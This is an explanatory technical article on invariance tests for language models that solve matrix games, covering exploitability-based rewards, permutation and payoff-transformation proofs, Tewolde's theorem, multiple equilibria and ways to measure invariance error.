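# Invariance tests for game-playing language models: permuted actions, shifted payoffs and rescaled payoffs

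## Matrix games, equilibria and the question an invariance test asks

In an invariance test, a researcher gives a language model a small game written as a table of payoffs and records the strategies it proposes. The researcher then changes the table in a way that preserves the game's solution, such as reordering the actions, adding 10 to every payoff or doubling every payoff, and compares the model's new answer with the old one. If the model works from the payoffs, it should choose the same strategies, wherever the actions now appear in the table. If it responds to an action's position or to numbers it has seen before, its choice may change. Researchers can run such a test in an afternoon, but it is much less clear what they can conclude from the result, and explaining why requires a little game theory.

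### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they differ. The table gives the payoffs of the first player, who by custom chooses the row while the second chooses the column.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
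|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 1 | −1 |
| Row plays tails | −1 | 1 |

This is a matrix game, in which the players each pick one action at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. It is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single matrix A describes it. When the row player picks action i and the column player picks action j, the row player receives Aᵢⱼ and the column player receives −Aᵢⱼ.

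A player who always takes the same action uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy sets a probability for each of the player's actions. If p lists the row player's probabilities and q lists the column player's, the row player's average payoff is pᵀAq, the sum of the table's entries, each weighted by the chance that play lands on it.

A player who knows the opponent's mixed strategy q can easily find a best response. The list Aq contains what each row earns on average against q, and any strategy that earns the largest number in that list is a best response. Suppose the column player shows heads 60% of the time. Heads then earns the row player 0.2 on average and tails loses 0.2, so the row player should always show heads. But a column player who notices this will switch to tails, the row player will follow, and the cycle will repeat. It stops only when both players show heads half the time, because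 every action then earns zero on average and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium, for any number of players, as a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium without randomizing. He also noted that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium, whereas in other games it can differ between equilibria. This makes zero-sum games convenient for testing, since it doesn't matter which equilibrium a model finds.

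Matching pennies is a little too symmetrical to be a good example of everything, so it helps to have a lopsided cousin. Raise the payoff for two heads from 1 to 7 and leave the rest:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 7 | −1 |
| Row plays tails | −1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, each player shows heads only one time in five, although most people first guess that the row player should now show heads more often. The row player's mix has to make the column player's average loss the same for heads and tails. If the row player shows heads with probability x, the column player loses 8x − 1 on average by showing heads and 1 − 2x by showing tails, and these are equal at x = 1/5. The same calculation for the column player's mix also gives 1/5.

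### Scoring an answer

Few answers from a language model are exact equilibria, so researchers need a measure of how far off an answer is. Exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. The row player could gain maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − pᵀAq, the best available row minus the current average. The column player wants the row player's payoff to be small, and so could gain pᵀAq − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ. When one adds the two, the middle term cancels:

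exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

The result is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has to know the equilibrium to compute it. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, turn it into a reward that does not depend on the size of the payoffs:

reward = 1 − exploitability / (2 × payoff range)

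where the payoff range is the largest number in the table minus the smallest.

In matching pennies, the payoffs have a range of 2. If both players mix evenly, Aq and pᵀA are both (0, 0), so exploitability is 0 and the reward is 1. If both always play their first action, heads, then Aq and pᵀA are both (1, −1). The maximum of Aq is 1 and the minimum of pᵀA is −1, so exploitability is 2. All of this exploitability comes from the column player, who loses a point every round and could win one by switching to tails. The reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

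That 0.5 is the lowest possible score. Nie and colleagues give the reward's range as 0 to 1, but an average payoff must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the table, so exploitability never exceeds the payoff range and the reward never falls below 0.5. Poor play can therefore earn a reward that looks high. A player who has memorized "half and half" and uses it on both sides of the lopsided game has an exploitability of 3 on a payoff range of 8, and scores 0.81. Nie and colleagues would count this as a failure, because they consider a game solved when the reward is above 0.90, which means an exploitability of less than a fifth of the payoff range.

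Papers also define exploitability differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, calls the sum of the two players' gains NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half that sum. The halved version is still in use, for example in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). Other authors take the larger of the two gains. If both players always show heads in matching pennies, the sum is 2, half the sum is 1 and the larger gain is 2.

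### What the model receives and returns

In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, the prompt gives the model the matrix as numbers. The model has to return two lists of probabilities, one for each player, in a fixed machine-readable format. For the lopsided game, a perfect reply would be 0.2 and 0.8 for each player. A short program reads the lists, rescales each so that it sums to 1, and computes the reward.

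The model writes this reply by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). This drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely tokens. The same prompt, describing the same game, can therefore produce different strategies on different runs. Nie and colleagues drew four replies per game at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the best for their main figures. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that replies may vary even when the model always takes the most likely token, because of details of software and hardware.

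A model first learns its probabilities by predicting text from what Barolo describes as a massive portion of the web. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, typically prompts paired with the desired replies. Nie and colleagues did this with randomly generated matrices, each paired with an equilibrium computed by a conventional solver.

The first stage is why a right answer to a famous game proves little. Textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias give the solution of matching pennies, so a model that replies "half and half" may be repeating what it has read. Nie and colleagues found that a model with perfect scores on textbook games solved only 34% of unnamed random games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

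Fresh numbers can rule out the recall of a finished solution. For repeated games, *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) instead checks in advance whether any well-known strategy is optimal. None was optimal in 17 of the 20 games that a model was given to solve, so a remembered strategy could not have been the right answer in those games. Both methods are less effective against rules of thumb, such as favouring the row with the biggest number or whichever option comes first, which will sometimes land near an equilibrium even in a new game. One can detect such a rule by holding the game fixed and varying what the rule might respond to.

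### Invariance and equivariance

How the answer should follow the game depends on the change. Invariance means that the output stays the same under a given change to the input. If every payoff in the lopsided game is doubled or increased by 10, both players should still show heads one time in five. Equivariance means that the output changes in step with the input. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) has the usual formula, f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)). Reordering the input and then applying the function f gives the same result as applying f first and then reordering its output.

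A single reordering can require one player's strategy to change and the other's to stay the same. Swapping the two rows of the lopsided game puts tails first for the row player, so that player's strategy should change from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2). The column player's strategy should stay the same, because that player's actions haven't changed. Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, state the two requirements separately for neural networks that predict equilibria: reordering a player's own actions should reorder that player's strategy, and reordering the opponent's actions should leave it unchanged. They prove that reordering an equilibrium along with the game always yields an equilibrium of the reordered game, and that an approximate equilibrium remains as good an approximation as before.

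Matching pennies would be useless for this check. Its solution is (0.5, 0.5) in either order, so a model that ignored the swap would still pass.

### A method from software testing

The idea of testing a system by relations between its outputs is older than language models. Software testers often have no practical way to know whether a program's output is right, which they call the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed taking a run that looks successful, deriving a related input from it, and checking that the two outputs are related as they would be in a correct program. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Confirming that no shorter path exists may be impractical, but a tester can request the route in the opposite direction, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug. Chen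 and colleagues require only the distances to agree, since two different paths may tie for shortest, and tests on games with several equilibria need the same care.

Zheng and colleagues, who surveyed 93 studies that combine this method with language models, describe such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation therefore indicates a fault, even if nobody knows which output is wrong. A relation that holds is weaker evidence, because a faulty program can satisfy it too.

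Small matrix games do not have the oracle problem, because the exploitability formula quickly grades any answer and a standard solver finds an equilibrium. The original motive for metamorphic testing is therefore missing, but another example from Chen and colleagues shows why the method can still be useful. They tested a program that solves systems of linear equations, where anyone can check a solution by substituting it back. The program's answer to one system of three equations was correct and would have passed that check. When they swapped the second and third equations, which does not change the solution, the program reported that there was none. One step of its procedure contained a mistake that the first input had not exposed.

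Invariance tests on games are diagnostic in much the same way. The reward already grades the answer, and the test is meant to help explain how the model reached it. In a game with a single equilibrium, two perfect answers satisfy the relation automatically, so the test adds nothing for a model that never errs. It becomes informative when answers are imperfect, as they mostly are in these experiments, because it can help show whether the errors come from the game itself or from how it was written down.

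Researchers can read the results in four ways. The first is that small errors show computation. Nie and colleagues take errors below 0.06 in their fine-tuned models as a sign of "genuine algorithmic behavior". The second is that large errors show dependence on presentation, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues count among the general characteristics of language models. The third is that passing does not identify an algorithm. Work by Duan and colleagues supports this reading, because it describes an averaging procedure that makes any equilibrium predictor respect reorderings, whether or not it predicts well. The fourth is that failing does not rule out competence. Duan and colleagues also show that in some games a predictor that respects every reordering cannot reach certain equilibria, so a player must break the symmetry to choose one of them. They studied purpose-built neural networks,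 so applying either argument to language models is an extrapolation.

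## Which changes leave the solution of a game unchanged

All four readings depend on knowing the right answer to the changed game. If a researcher accidentally moves the equilibrium, repeating the old strategies is a mistake and changing them may be correct. In a two-player zero-sum game, reordering the actions, exchanging the players, a payoff shift and payoff scaling always preserve the equilibrium.

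| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 |

If the row player picks row 1 with probability x, the column player loses 3x − 2(1 − x) = 5x − 2 on average in column 1 and 1 − 2x in column 2. These losses are equal at x = 3/7. The same calculation for the column player gives a probability of 2/7 for column 1. The only equilibrium is therefore p = (3/7, 4/7) and q = (2/7, 5/7), and the value of the game, which is the row player's average win, is 1/7. All four probabilities are different, so any swap of rows, columns or players will be visible in the answer.

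### The four changes and their proofs

To reorder the rows, one multiplies A by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The new table is PA, and the row player's strategy, reordered in the same way, is Pp. Multiplying by Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so PᵀP has no effect and

(Pp)ᵀ(PA)q = pᵀPᵀPAq = pᵀAq

Every pair of strategies in the new game gives the same payoffs as its counterpart in the old one. This includes pairs in which one player deviates, so if no deviation raised a player's payoff in the old game, none does in the new one. Swapping the rows of the example changes p to (4/7, 3/7) and leaves q unchanged. The proof for columns is the same, and swapping them instead changes q to (5/7, 2/7) and leaves p unchanged.

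Exchanging the players means that whoever chose the column now chooses the row. The rows and columns of the table have to trade places, which gives the transpose Aᵀ. The signs have to flip as well, because the table lists the row player's payoffs and the row player is now somebody else. The new table is −Aᵀ. An average payoff is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing, and

qᵀ(−Aᵀ)p = −pᵀAq

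The right-hand side is the old column player's payoff. Each person therefore has the same payoffs as before and should play the same strategy in the other role. In the example, −Aᵀ is [[−3, 2], [1, −1]]. The new row player uses (2/7, 5/7), the new column player uses (3/7, 4/7), and the value is −1/7.

One proof covers payoff shifts and payoff scaling. Multiply every entry by a positive number s and then add c. The probabilities sum to 1, so the average of c is just c, and the row player's average payoff becomes

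s × pᵀAq + c

A player tests a deviation by subtracting the average payoff of one strategy from that of another. The constant c cancels in the subtraction and every gain or loss is multiplied by s, so a deviation that did not raise the player's average payoff before still doesn't. With s = 2 and c = 5, the table becomes [[11, 3], [1, 7]]. The column player now loses in every cell, but both players should play exactly as they did before. The value of the game changes to 2/7 + 5 = 37/7.

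| Change | New table | p | q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [[3, −1], [−2, 1]] | (3/7, 4/7) | (2/7, 5/7) | 1/7 |
| Swap the rows | [[−2, 1], [3, −1]] | (4/7, 3/7) | (2/7, 5/7) | 1/7 |
| Swap the columns | [[−1, 3], [1, −2]] | (3/7, 4/7) | (5/7, 2/7) | 1/7 |
| Exchange the players | [[−3, 2], [1, −1]] | (2/7, 5/7) | (3/7, 4/7) | −1/7 |
| Double and add 5 | [[11, 3], [1, 7]] | (3/7, 4/7) | (2/7, 5/7) | 37/7 |

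Wrong answers behave just as predictably. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, prove that if nobody can gain more than ε by deviating in the old game, nobody can gain more than sε in the new one. Suppose a model answers "half and half" for both players. Its exploitability is 1 in the original game and 2 in the game with doubled payoffs. But the payoff range also doubles, from 5 to 10, so the reward is 0.9 both times. (A player who makes random errors, and fewer of them when more is at stake, would respond to the scale, but the equilibrium does not.)

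The factor s must be positive because a negative factor reverses a player's preferences. If row 1 always gives the row player a payoff of 1 and row 2 always gives 0, the player should choose row 1, but should choose row 2 after the payoffs are multiplied by −1. The example does not show this reversal. Each player's mix gives the other's two actions the same average payoff, and these averages stay equal when their signs change, so both strategies remain the same. For the same reason, the example would not reveal a missing minus sign in −Aᵀ.

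### Shifts that depend on the opponent

Outside zero-sum games, each player has a separate table of payoffs, and the safe changes are more varied. Each player's payoffs may have their own positive multiplier. They may also shift by an amount that depends on what the other players do. If uᵢ(k) is player i's payoff when k lists everyone's actions, and k₋ᵢ is the same list without player i's own action, the rule is

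uᵢ′(k) = αᵢ × uᵢ(k) + cᵢ(k₋ᵢ), with αᵢ > 0

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of a player who receives 10 extra dollars whenever the opponent plays his third strategy. The bonus is a windfall. She gets it whichever action she takes, so it cannot affect her choice. In symbols, the difference between her actions i and h against the opponent's action j is

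(αAᵢⱼ + cⱼ) − (αAₕⱼ + cⱼ) = α(Aᵢⱼ − Aₕⱼ)

and averaging over the opponent's actions doesn't bring the bonus back.

This rule makes most of the numbers in a small game redundant. A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, but Marris and colleagues show that two numbers are enough to determine its equilibria. They leave aside the trivial case where a player's payoffs depend only on what others do. In *Decomposition of Games*, Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2022) call such payoffs the "nonstrategic" component of a game. A player with only nonstrategic payoffs can play any strategy in equilibrium. Marris and colleagues recommend drawing test games from the reduced space because the common method, filling a table with uniformly random numbers, may not cover the different strategic situations evenly.

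Adding a bonus to a single column of a zero-sum table can change the solution. Adding 2 to column 1 of the example gives [[5, −1], [0, 1]]. The column player now loses 2 more by choosing column 1, which changes that player's comparison between the columns. If the row player chooses row 1 with probability x, the column player's expected losses in the two columns are 5x and 1 − 2x, which are equal at x = 1/7. The equilibrium therefore moves from p = (3/7, 4/7) to p = (1/7, 6/7), while q stays at (2/7, 5/7).

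The player who changes strategy is the one whose incentives stayed the same, because in a mixed equilibrium each player's probabilities have to keep the *other* player indifferent, as in the lopsided version of matching pennies. To give the row player a bonus without changing either player's strategy, a researcher has to write two tables, adding the bonus to the row player's table and leaving the column player's payoffs at −A. The game is then no longer zero-sum. A uniform payoff shift keeps the strategies the same without a second table, because the column player loses the same extra amount in every column.

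Scaling can also move the equilibrium if it applies to only some of the opponent's actions. Suppose the row player's payoffs double in column 1 only, and the column player's payoffs don't change. The row player's best reply to each single column stays the same, since doubling two numbers doesn't change which is larger, but the column player's equilibrium probabilities q change from (2/7, 5/7) to (1/6, 5/6). Marris and colleagues prove the general rule for calculating the new probabilities from the old: divide each of the opponent's probabilities by the factor applied to that action, then rescale them to sum to 1.

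*Self-test on dominant strategies, dominated strategies, and Nash equilibrium*, an exercise sheet for students, mentions that changing the payoffs can affect the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium even if the payoffs stay in the same order. Cubing every payoff in the example gives [[27, −1], [−8, 1]]. Their order stays the same, but the probability of row 1 falls from 3/7 to 9/37, and that of column 1 from 2/7 to 2/37.

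### Tewolde's theorem

Tewolde's theorem settles whether any other changes leave the solution unchanged, among those that act on each payoff separately. A player's new payoff in a cell may depend only on that player's old payoff in the same cell, but the function can be anything and can differ for every player and cell. One of Tewolde's examples raises one payoff to the fifth power, replaces another with its sign and sets a third to zero.

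The theorem states that if such a change preserves the set of equilibria in *every* game with the given numbers of players and actions, it must be a positive affine transformation. The proof applies the change to carefully chosen games.

In a game that pays every player the same amount z in every cell, nobody can gain by deviating, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium and must remain one after the change. All of a player's actions must therefore still pay the same against any given choice by the opponents. Since this holds for any z, the function applied to a player's payoff can depend on the opponents' actions but not on the player's own.

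In a game where all players but one get zero in every cell, the equilibria are exactly the strategy combinations in which the remaining player plays a best response. A change that preserves all equilibria must therefore also preserve all best responses.

For the last step, suppose an opponent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. Let f and g be the functions that the change applies to the player's payoffs against the first and second of these actions. The player's first action gives z against the opponent's first action and w′ against the second, while every other action gives w and z′ respectively. The player's first action is a best response exactly when z − w ≥ z′ − w′ before the change, and exactly when f(z) − f(w) ≥ g(z′) − g(w′) after it. These conditions must agree for all values of the four payoffs, so f and g must turn equal differences into equal differences. Since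 f and g are increasing, they must be straight lines with the same slope. The slope is the payoff scaling, and the intercept is the shift, which may depend on the opponent's action.

The word "every" is essential because the theorem doesn't rule out transformations that happen to be harmless in a particular game, as multiplying by −1 was in the worked example. A later version of Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) discusses a less accidental case from earlier work by Luchuan Liu. The row player's three actions have payoffs (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4) against the opponent's two columns. Changing the second action's payoffs to (2, 5) leaves every best response unchanged, even though no positive affine transformation connects the two tables. In both, the first action is best if the opponent plays column 1 at least two-thirds of the time, the second if at most one-third, and the third in between.

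The theorem also does not cover changes chosen by examining the whole payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Tewolde and Conitzer show that cutting the column player's payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1 leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because the row player never cooperates.

The theorem also does not by itself show that zero-sum games have no other safe changes. Its proof relies on a game where one player has something at stake and the others get nothing, and that game is not zero-sum. The theorem does explain why researchers keep returning to shifts and scalings, since these are the only safe formulas they can apply to the payoffs of any game without first studying its structure.

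### Names, units and isomorphic games

Reordering actions and exchanging players are not covered by the theorem, since they move payoffs from one cell to another. Game theorists describe them as isomorphisms. Two games are isomorphic if one can match up their players, and match up the actions of matched players, so that matching choices give matching payoffs. If π matches the players and φ matches the actions, the condition is

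u′_π(i)(φ(k)) = uᵢ(k)

for every player i and every combination of actions k. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *NfgTransformer*, call this version strong isomorphism, and it includes all the reorderings and exchanges above. Definitions vary, and Ham (2019), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, compares three of them and the properties that each preserves.

A symmetry is an isomorphism from a game to itself. Matching pennies has one that exchanges the players and also swaps heads and tails for one of them. The swap is needed because one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, prove that deciding whether two games are isomorphic is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes, a problem for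 which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Invariance tests avoid this difficulty because the researcher makes the second game from the first and so knows how their actions correspond.

Game theorists have long required that a solution ignore names and units. Nash (1951) defined the symmetries of a game in *Non-Cooperative Games* and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that all its symmetries leave unchanged. In his work on bargaining, he also required that the solution not depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* gives a practical reason for this requirement, since people could otherwise manipulate the outcome by rescaling the utilities they declare. Harsanyi and Selten made both kinds of invariance part of their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection.

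In standard theory, payoffs represent a player's preferences among gambles, and Tewolde recalls the classical result that such numbers are unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Doubling every payoff and adding 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. This assumes that the payoffs are utilities. If they are dollars, a cautious player may have good reason to treat a game with ten times the stakes differently.

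### Games with several equilibria

When a game has more than one equilibrium, the whole set moves with the game. A rule that selects one member of the set need not. Suppose the second row of the worked example appears twice:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | −2 | 1 |

The row player should still choose row 1 with probability 3/7, but can divide the remaining 4/7 between the two copies in any way. Suppose a solver breaks the tie by order and always returns (3/7, 4/7, 0). If a researcher swaps the copies, the table looks the same, so the solver returns (3/7, 4/7, 0) again, but equivariance would require (3/7, 0, 4/7). The solver fails the test even though both of its answers are exact equilibria with a reward of 1, so the failure would appear in a strategy distance but not in a reward difference.

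Only an even split between the repeated actions, (3/7, 2/7, 2/7), passes. Liu and colleagues prove that an equivariant network must give repeated actions equal probability. In zero-sum games, an equivariant rule always exists. For example, the rule can choose each player's equilibrium strategy with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Tewolde and colleagues show that an equilibrium respecting all the symmetries of a zero-sum game can be found efficiently, even without identifying them. Choosing this equilibrium doesn't lower either player's expected payoff, since all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value.

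In other games, requiring that the solution not depend on the order of actions can greatly reduce the players' payoffs. One of Nash's examples gives both players 1 if they choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. It has three equilibria: both players choose their first action, both choose their second, or both mix evenly. Swapping the order of both players' actions leaves the table unchanged, so a deterministic rule must give the same answer before and after the swap. The even mix is the only equilibrium for which that answer refers to the same strategies both times, and it earns each player −4.5 on average. The rule "both choose the first action listed" earns each player 1 but fails the test. This is why equivariant predictors cannot reach certain equilibria, as Duan and colleagues showed.

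Breaking symmetry isn't always wise, though. In the game of chicken that Tewolde and colleagues discuss, two players can each yield or hold firm. Both get 0 if both yield, and both get −10 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player yields 90% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. In two other equilibria, just one player yields, but if each player aims for the equilibrium that favors them, both hold firm and get −10. When a game has several equilibria like this, a researcher testing only for knowledge of equilibria should accept any member of the reordered set, because requiring the counterpart of the first answer also tests the rule for selecting among them.

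## How an invariance error is measured

An invariance error is the difference between a model's answer after a change to the game and the answer that should follow from its original one. Researchers measure this error in several ways, and the choice matters because the same two answers can have an error of zero on one measure and the largest possible error on another.

### The test step by step

On zero-sum games, a test has six steps:

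1. Draw a game, preferably one with a single equilibrium and unequal probabilities, so that a reordering shows up in the answer.
2. Change it by reordering the rows or columns, adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by a positive number.
3. Give the model both versions in separate conversations, so that it cannot copy its first answer.
4. Undo any reordering. If the change swapped the rows, swap the row player's two probabilities back.
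5. Compare the two answers.
6. Repeat with many games and many changes, and average the results.

In the previous section's example, [[3, −1], [−2, 1]], a model might give the row player the strategy (0.4, 0.6), then answer (0.7, 0.3) after the researcher swaps the rows. Swapping the probabilities back gives (0.3, 0.7), so the model has moved a tenth of the probability from the first action to the second. A researcher who forgot this fourth step would compare (0.4, 0.6) with (0.7, 0.3) and find an error three times as large.

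### Comparing rewards

Nie and colleagues compute the reward difference, which is the difference between the rewards that the two answers receive, each in its own version of the game. This makes the fourth step unnecessary. It also treats all equilibria of a game as equally good, so a model can switch between them without penalty. Because the reward lies between 0.5 and 1, the difference cannot exceed 0.5. A difference of 0.05 is a tenth of that maximum and means that exploitability, relative to the payoff range, has changed by 0.1.

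Matching pennies exposes the weakness of this measure. Suppose a model always answers "first row, first column", whatever the table contains. In the original game both players then show heads, and the reward is 0.5, the lowest possible. Swapping the rows gives this table:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays tails | −1 | 1 |
| Row plays heads | 1 | −1 |

The model again puts all the probability on the first row and the first column. Aq and pᵀA are now both (−1, 1), so exploitability is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The reward difference is 0, the same as for a perfect solver, but the row player has switched from always showing heads to always showing tails. Undoing the swap turns the second answer, (1, 0), into (0, 1), so the distance between the two strategies is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2, the largest possible.

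The reward doesn't reflect this because it adds together what the two players could gain by deviating. Before the swap, the column player could gain 2 and the row player nothing. The swap reverses these gains, so the total is still 2. A researcher who recorded the two gains separately would have noticed the change.

In a less symmetrical game, the model that always picks the first action does show some invariance error. In the worked example, its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when the rows are swapped. An error of 0.1 seems small for a model that ignores the payoffs.

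Payoff shifts and payoff scaling are an even easier test when the measure is the reward. Suppose the researcher multiplies every payoff by s and adds c, and the model repeats its earlier strategies. As the previous section explained, c cancels out of every gain from deviating, while exploitability and the payoff range both grow by the factor s. This gives

new reward = 1 − (s × exploitability) / (2 × s × payoff range) = old reward

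This holds for any strategies, good or bad, so under a shift or a scaling, a reward difference measures only a change in the quality of the strategies. A model that gives the same answer to every game has an error of exactly zero, and so does a model that replaces a bad strategy with another that is equally bad.

High rewards alone can also keep the difference small. If two answers both score at least 0.97, their rewards cannot differ by more than 0.03, so a small difference adds little information beyond the rewards themselves. The result also depends on whether the differences are averaged with their signs or as absolute values. If a change raises the reward by 0.2 in half the games and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the average signed difference is 0, while the average absolute difference is 0.2. Nie and colleagues report a "mean reward difference", which could mean either.

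### Comparing strategies

A strategy distance compares the answers themselves. If p is the row player's strategy in the original game and p̃ is the strategy in the changed game with any reordering undone, then

strategy distance = Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̃ᵢ|

This is the L1 distance, which runs from 0 to 2 for each player. Half of it is the total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one strategy into the other. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) describes a squared version as one of the simplest ways to measure equivariance in a neural network. One computes the output for the changed input, applies the matching change to the original output, and takes the squared distance between the two.

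A small strategy distance guarantees a small reward difference. Moving a share t of the column player's probability changes the average payoff of any row by at most t times the payoff range, and the same is true with the players exchanged. Dividing by twice the payoff range, as the reward does, gives

reward difference ≤ (row player's total variation + column player's total variation) / 2

The reverse does not hold, as the always-first model demonstrates.

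But a strategy distance can also raise a false alarm. The previous section described a game with two identical rows, where a solver can fail an equivariance test with two perfect answers. Rows that are merely similar cause the same trouble. Add a third row to the worked example that is very slightly worse than the second:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 |
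| Row 3 | −2 | 0.99 |

The row player's only equilibrium strategy is (3/7, 4/7, 0). Suppose a model finds it, but gives the same list after the researcher swaps rows 2 and 3, which puts 4/7 of the probability on the slightly worse row. The strategy distance is 8/7, more than half the maximum. If the column player keeps the equilibrium strategy, the model's reward falls only from 1 to 0.9994. This is a serious failure if the researcher wants to know whether the model responds to row order, but not if the researcher wants to know how much reward it loses.

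### When the model returns moves

Many experiments ask the model for a single move, as a real game would. One reply reveals almost nothing about the model's strategy, so the researcher has to run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often the model picks each action across versions.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models twelve versions of a variant of matching pennies. The versions differed in the letters that named the actions and in the order that listed them. The three models that he ran on his own hardware answered each version 40 times for every set of payoffs. Google's Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Half of the versions listed one action first and half listed the other, so the pooled share of each action was 50%, which is the equilibrium probability in the most symmetrical form of the game.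 Comparing the versions before pooling them reveals that the model always chose the first-listed action.

Foster also calculates how often two replies to the same prompt agree. If a player picks one of two actions with probability x, two of its replies agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is one half for an even mix. Gemma 4's agreement rate in this case was 100%. The rate distinguishes a model that randomizes its reply to each prompt from one that gives a fixed reply to each prompt, even if those replies average out to a mix across prompts.

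*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) discusses another measure for comparing frequencies, the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the model's answer changes. It is easy to understand but coarse. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.95 to 0.85, that answer is still the most likely one, so a flip rate based on the most likely answer stays at zero, while the total variation distance is 0.1.

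The Kullback–Leibler divergence also registers such shifts. For two sets of frequencies P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k))

It becomes infinite if an action occurs under P and never under Q. This is a practical problem with language models, because they often play an action in every single reply. A single exception among 40 replies can then make the divergence infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each set of frequencies with their average, M:

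JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is symmetric, and with logarithms to base 2 it lies between 0 and 1. The shift from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02.

An invariance test can give different results for the same model depending on whether it measures moves or stated probabilities. Foster read 16 of the replies in which Gemma 4 reasoned before answering. In all 16, the model calculated the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. A test based on stated probabilities might have shown invariance in these replies, while the result of a test based on moves would depend on how the model breaks ties.

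### The spread over all versions of a game

Comparing an original with one changed version gives the original a special status it does not deserve, since either could have come first. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, use a measure without this defect. Their models predict physical quantities, such as the forces on atoms, which should rotate when the material rotates. They rotate the input in many ways, turn each prediction back to the original orientation and calculate how widely the results spread around their average:

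equivariance error = √(average of ‖turned-back output − average turned-back output‖²)

The error is zero only if all the turned-back outputs coincide.

The same formula works for reordered games. A 2×2 game has four versions, because the rows and columns can each be put in two orders. In matching pennies, the always-first model's row strategy, converted back to the original order, is (1, 0) in two versions and (0, 1) in the other two. The average is (0.5, 0.5) and each answer lies √0.5 from it, so the spread is about 0.71. A 3×3 game has 36 versions, a 5×5 game has 14,400 and a 7×7 game has more than 25 million, so researchers have to draw a random sample of versions for larger games.

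Domina and colleagues point out that some families of transformations have no uniform average because they extend without limit. Payoff shifts and payoff scalings are two such families. Nobody can draw a constant uniformly from all the numbers, so the researcher must choose a range, and the measured error is specific to that range.

In the median case, the physical models' equivariance error was 10% of their prediction error for energies and 31% for forces. A similar measure for games would divide the reward difference by the average shortfall from a perfect reward. If a model's rewards average 0.95 out of 1 and differ by 0.04 between versions, the ratio is 80%, so presentation affects most of what the model gets wrong. For a model that averages 0.7, the same difference gives a ratio of about 13%.

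The table applies the measures to the row player's answers in the two examples above.

| Measure | Possible values | Always-first model in matching pennies | Model that confuses two nearly equal rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| Strategy distance (L1) | 0 to 2 | 2 | 1.14 |
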